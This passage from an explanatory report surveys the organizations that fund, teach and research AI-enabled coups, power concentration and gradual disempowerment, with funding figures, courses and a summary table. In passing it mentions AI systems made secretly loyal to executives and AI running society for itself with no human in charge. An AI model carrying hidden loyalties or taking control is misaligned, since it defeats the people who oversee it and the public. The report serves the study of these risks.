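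Despite the high rating, Hadshar advises most readers to keep the danger in mind rather than work on it directly, and recommends the work mainly to people well placed to do it. Publicity could give ambitious people ideas or start a race to seize power. Safeguards can also move the danger elsewhere. For example, closer government oversight of AI companies would make it harder for an executive to stage a coup but could make it easier for an official.

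80,000 Hours interviewed Davidson about coups on its podcast in 2025. Wiblin recorded a long conversation with Duvenaud about gradual disempowerment that August, but doubted several of Duvenaud's main claims.

### The Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, funded work on power concentration before either founding paper came out. Its program *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* offered up to $4 million, with rounds of review beginning in July and October 2024. Emilia Javorsky discussed the program on the institute's podcast in *Emilia Javorsky on how AI Concentrates Power*.

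The call for proposals covered much of what the two papers would later argue. It warned of governments with total surveillance and companies more powerful than elected governments. It also warned that no human might be in charge, because AI able to run large parts of society for someone could also run them for itself. The suggested topics included how people could keep some agency once their labor had no value, and AI assistants loyal to individuals, which Drago and Laine later favored too. The institute advised against projects likely to transfer power to AI systems, even if they spread that power widely.

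It made 13 awards, mostly for work on the power of companies and governments. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* planned articles on how AI developers gain influence over politics, information and the military. The news organizations CalMatters and The Markup planned to track AI companies' campaign contributions and lobbying. The Institute for Security and Technology set out to examine when national security should affect antitrust decisions about AI.

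A few awards relate more closely to the coup report. One paid for an index of how AI contributes to authoritarianism, including in mature democracies. Another funded a review of surveillance laws and research on emergency powers, to identify the most likely ways AI could concentrate power. Formation Research, a small group that studies how power structures could become permanent, planned to forecast such outcomes and test how AI systems contribute to them. That project is relevant to both concerns, because a society could get stuck with a dictator or with institutions that no longer serve people.

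The Future of Life Institute funded research and also gave these ideas airtime. In 2025, Gus Docker interviewed Davidson on coups and Drago on the intelligence curse for its podcast. The institute also broadcast interviews with Duvenaud and Ammann. Its grants can't count as support for the founding papers, because it asked for proposals before those papers existed.

### Longview Philanthropy

Longview Philanthropy's 2026 call was the first of these funding efforts to draw on both arguments after they had been named. Longview expected typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year, over 6 to 18 months, and offered separate career funding for people moving into the field. Applications closed on July 2.

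Several of its 12 priority areas follow the coup report closely. Longview wanted methods for detecting secret loyalties, command structures that stop a few people from controlling a network of autonomous weapons, and AI that follows the law. It asked what a law-following AI should do with an order that looks valid but that a court would probably strike down. Davidson and colleagues had raised a similar problem about presidents and courts.

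Longview's area, "political economy for a changed world," is closer to Drago and Laine's work and to the disempowerment paper. Longview warned of the intelligence curse and asked for research on new kinds of taxation and redistribution, as well as AI tools that help citizens understand what is happening.

But Longview asked applicants to focus tightly on how AI could give a small group extreme power. A study of how taxes on AI companies could free a president from depending on voters would fit well. A study of how AI-run companies could leave everyone powerless, including their owners, would fit less well, and applicants might have to argue that a few people would hold power for at least part of the time. Longview would consider other proposals but said it was less likely to fund them.

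In *New RFP on extreme power concentration*, the program officer who launched the call for proposals said the problem might be one of the most important and neglected in the world. Longview and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had already evaluated and endorsed Forethought, and both were recommending it to donors. Open Philanthropy had also employed two of the coup report's authors. Much of the support for this work therefore comes from a fairly small network of people who know one another.

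### Courses and mentoring

BlueDot Impact, which runs free courses on AI safety, has taught both subjects to many newcomers. According to its *AGI Strategy* page, its main course takes 25 hours, spread over five days or five weeks. Participants read and write on their own, then meet in groups of about eight. BlueDot has trained 12,000 people across all its courses, many of them before either paper existed.

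An earlier version of this BlueDot Impact course treated coups and gradual disempowerment as separate options. For power concentration, Unit 3 assigned the coup report and a summary of *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress. For gradual disempowerment, it assigned *The Intelligence Curse*, a summary of the disempowerment paper, and the first part of *AI and Leviathan*. The full disempowerment paper was optional.

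BlueDot Impact didn't treat the two options quite equally. The coup report was also among the main readings in its introduction to the different threats, which came before participants chose an option. Someone who chose pandemics would therefore have come across the argument about coups but might have missed the one about gradual disempowerment. But BlueDot Impact allotted 85 minutes to the disempowerment option and 50 to power concentration.

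A newer outline has replaced these options with sections on loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse. Coups fit naturally under authoritarianism, while gradual disempowerment could go under either authoritarianism or loss of control.

Two other courses, both from BlueDot Impact, have used the material. *Unit 5* of the technical safety course lists the coup report next to the summary of the disempowerment paper. In the governance course, *Grappling with the Intelligence Explosion* makes the coup report optional but urges anyone who hasn't read it to do so. It also recommends Hadshar's article, noting that the article covers gradual disempowerment as well. BlueDot's podcast has released a reading of part of *The Intelligence Curse*.

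Courses can reach people who would not have looked for the subject themselves. In *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, Collins (2026) recalls that the weekly discussions in the AGI Strategy course sent him "down the rabbit hole of gradual disempowerment". He had previously argued for handing more decisions to AI, citing decades of research in which statistical prediction outperformed human judgment in some fields. He still thinks society should capture those benefits, but worries about where handing over decisions could lead. This is one participant's experience, so it doesn't show how often the course has that effect.

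MATS offers more specialized training. Its *Forethought* page lists Davidson, Moorhouse and Mia Taylor as mentors who each meet weekly with their researchers. Their topics include power concentration, when to hand power to superhuman AI, and how good or bad a world of many competing powers would be. Drago and Laine run a separate program at MATS on keeping people economically useful, so a new researcher can study either problem there, with different mentors.

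### The disempowerment authors' own institutions

"Gradual Disempowerment" has six authors, who came from universities, a government agency and small research groups. None of these organizations is known mainly for work on coups. The closest connection is at Mila, Krueger's institute. The Future of Life Institute gave Mila one of its 13 grants, to simulate online discussions and test defenses against AI manipulation, particularly before elections.

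This is more relevant to what Hadshar calls epistemic interference than to robot armies or secret loyalties. A coup plotter might use the same kind of manipulation, but so might a company that only wants a favorable law. Mila also has many researchers, so the grant is weak evidence of Krueger's own interests.

Duvenaud also helped organize the Post-AGI workshops, which are about how societies might work once AI can do most human jobs. Ammann took part in the conversation on checks and balances while working at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, but that doesn't mean the agency researches coups.

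### What each organization did

The table covers research, funding, teaching and airtime. A call for proposals counts as funding even if it predates the founding papers, and airtime doesn't imply that the host agreed with the guest.

| Organization | Support | Coups and power concentration | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Research | Coup report, April 2025; follow-up planned for 2026 | In scope from March 2025, but not named in the 2026 plans |
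| Forethought | Funding | Seed funding for outsiders, with a deadline of February 2026 | Only where it overlaps with power concentration |
| Forethought | Airtime | Hadshar and Ammann, December 2025 | Douglas and Duvenaud, autumn 2025 |
| 80,000 Hours | Research | Articles in April and December 2025 | Part of the December 2025 article |
| 80,000 Hours | Airtime | Davidson, 2025 | Duvenaud, recorded August 2025 and released January 2026 |
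| Future of Life Institute | Funding | Up to $4 million, with reviews from July 2024 | Some related topics in the same call |
| Future of Life Institute | Airtime | Davidson, 2025 | Drago, 2025; Duvenaud |
| Longview Philanthropy | Funding | Call closed July 2026 | Intelligence curse included in the same call |
| BlueDot Impact | Teaching | Coup report in three courses, 2025–2026 | Paper or its summary in two courses, 2025–2026 |
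| MATS | Teaching | Forethought's mentors, 2026 | Drago and Laine's program, 2026 |

### The size of the field

Hadshar knew of a few dozen people at a handful of organizations working to reduce the risk of AI-enabled power concentration, and even fewer doing so full time. As of September 2025, she knew of only one public grant round on the subject, worth $4 million, though more money was available privately. That was almost certainly the Future of Life Institute's round, which matches in subject and size.

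The institute expected to award between $1 million and $4 million. If it gave the full $4 million, the 13 projects would have received about $308,000 each on average, and some could have spread the money over up to three years. Hadshar's figures cover power concentration, so they don't show how many people were working on forms of gradual disempowerment in which no human ends up in charge.

Funding had grown by 2026. When Forethought launched, it had enough money from two wealthy donors to last until about March 2026, and was seeking another $1 million to $2 million. When it asked for more on November 21, 2025, it planned to spend at least $4.1 million in 2026 on the equivalent of about 13 full-time staff, or $5.1 million on about 16 if it received more donations. Even the smaller budget is slightly more than the institute's entire program could award, though that budget also pays for research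 on subjects such as space governance. Forethought was still recruiting researchers in August 2026.

Longview's call could add much more funding. Two grants at the top of its expected range would cost as much per year as the institute's whole program at its largest. Longview was also willing to fund larger projects and offer successful ones bigger renewals.

The number of specialists may have grown more slowly than the funding. In a 2026 LessWrong post, a researcher at EuroSafeAI, another group in the field, guessed that perhaps a dozen people worked on extreme power concentration full time, and thought most of the work came from Forethought, Formation Research and EuroSafeAI. Hadshar's earlier count included people who worked on it part time, so the difference doesn't show that the field had shrunk. Neither figure comes from a careful survey.

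AI companies have also begun to hire for this work. In August 2026, OpenAI's new Strategic Futures team launched a blog about how to preserve individual rights and agency as AI transforms society. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) wrote that the team was founded on the idea that concentration of power is the largest and most serious category of long-term risk.

Ball combines the concern about automated armies in the coup report with the intelligence curse. He adds that people could be on their way to disempowerment even if they still voted.

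Ball wants power balanced so that no company, government or small group can dominate the rest, and people keep broad control over the AI they use. He doesn't favor decentralizing power as much as possible, because any malicious person might then be able to harm millions. He thinks AI actions that could injure bystanders or damage their property should be traceable to a responsible person or organization, but that people should still be able to use AI anonymously in other cases.

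A team inside OpenAI is well placed to study these problems but has a conflict of interest, since executives at companies like OpenAI are, according to the coup report, the people most likely to make AI systems secretly loyal to them. Ball's post gives his own views and doesn't commit OpenAI to any particular safeguard.
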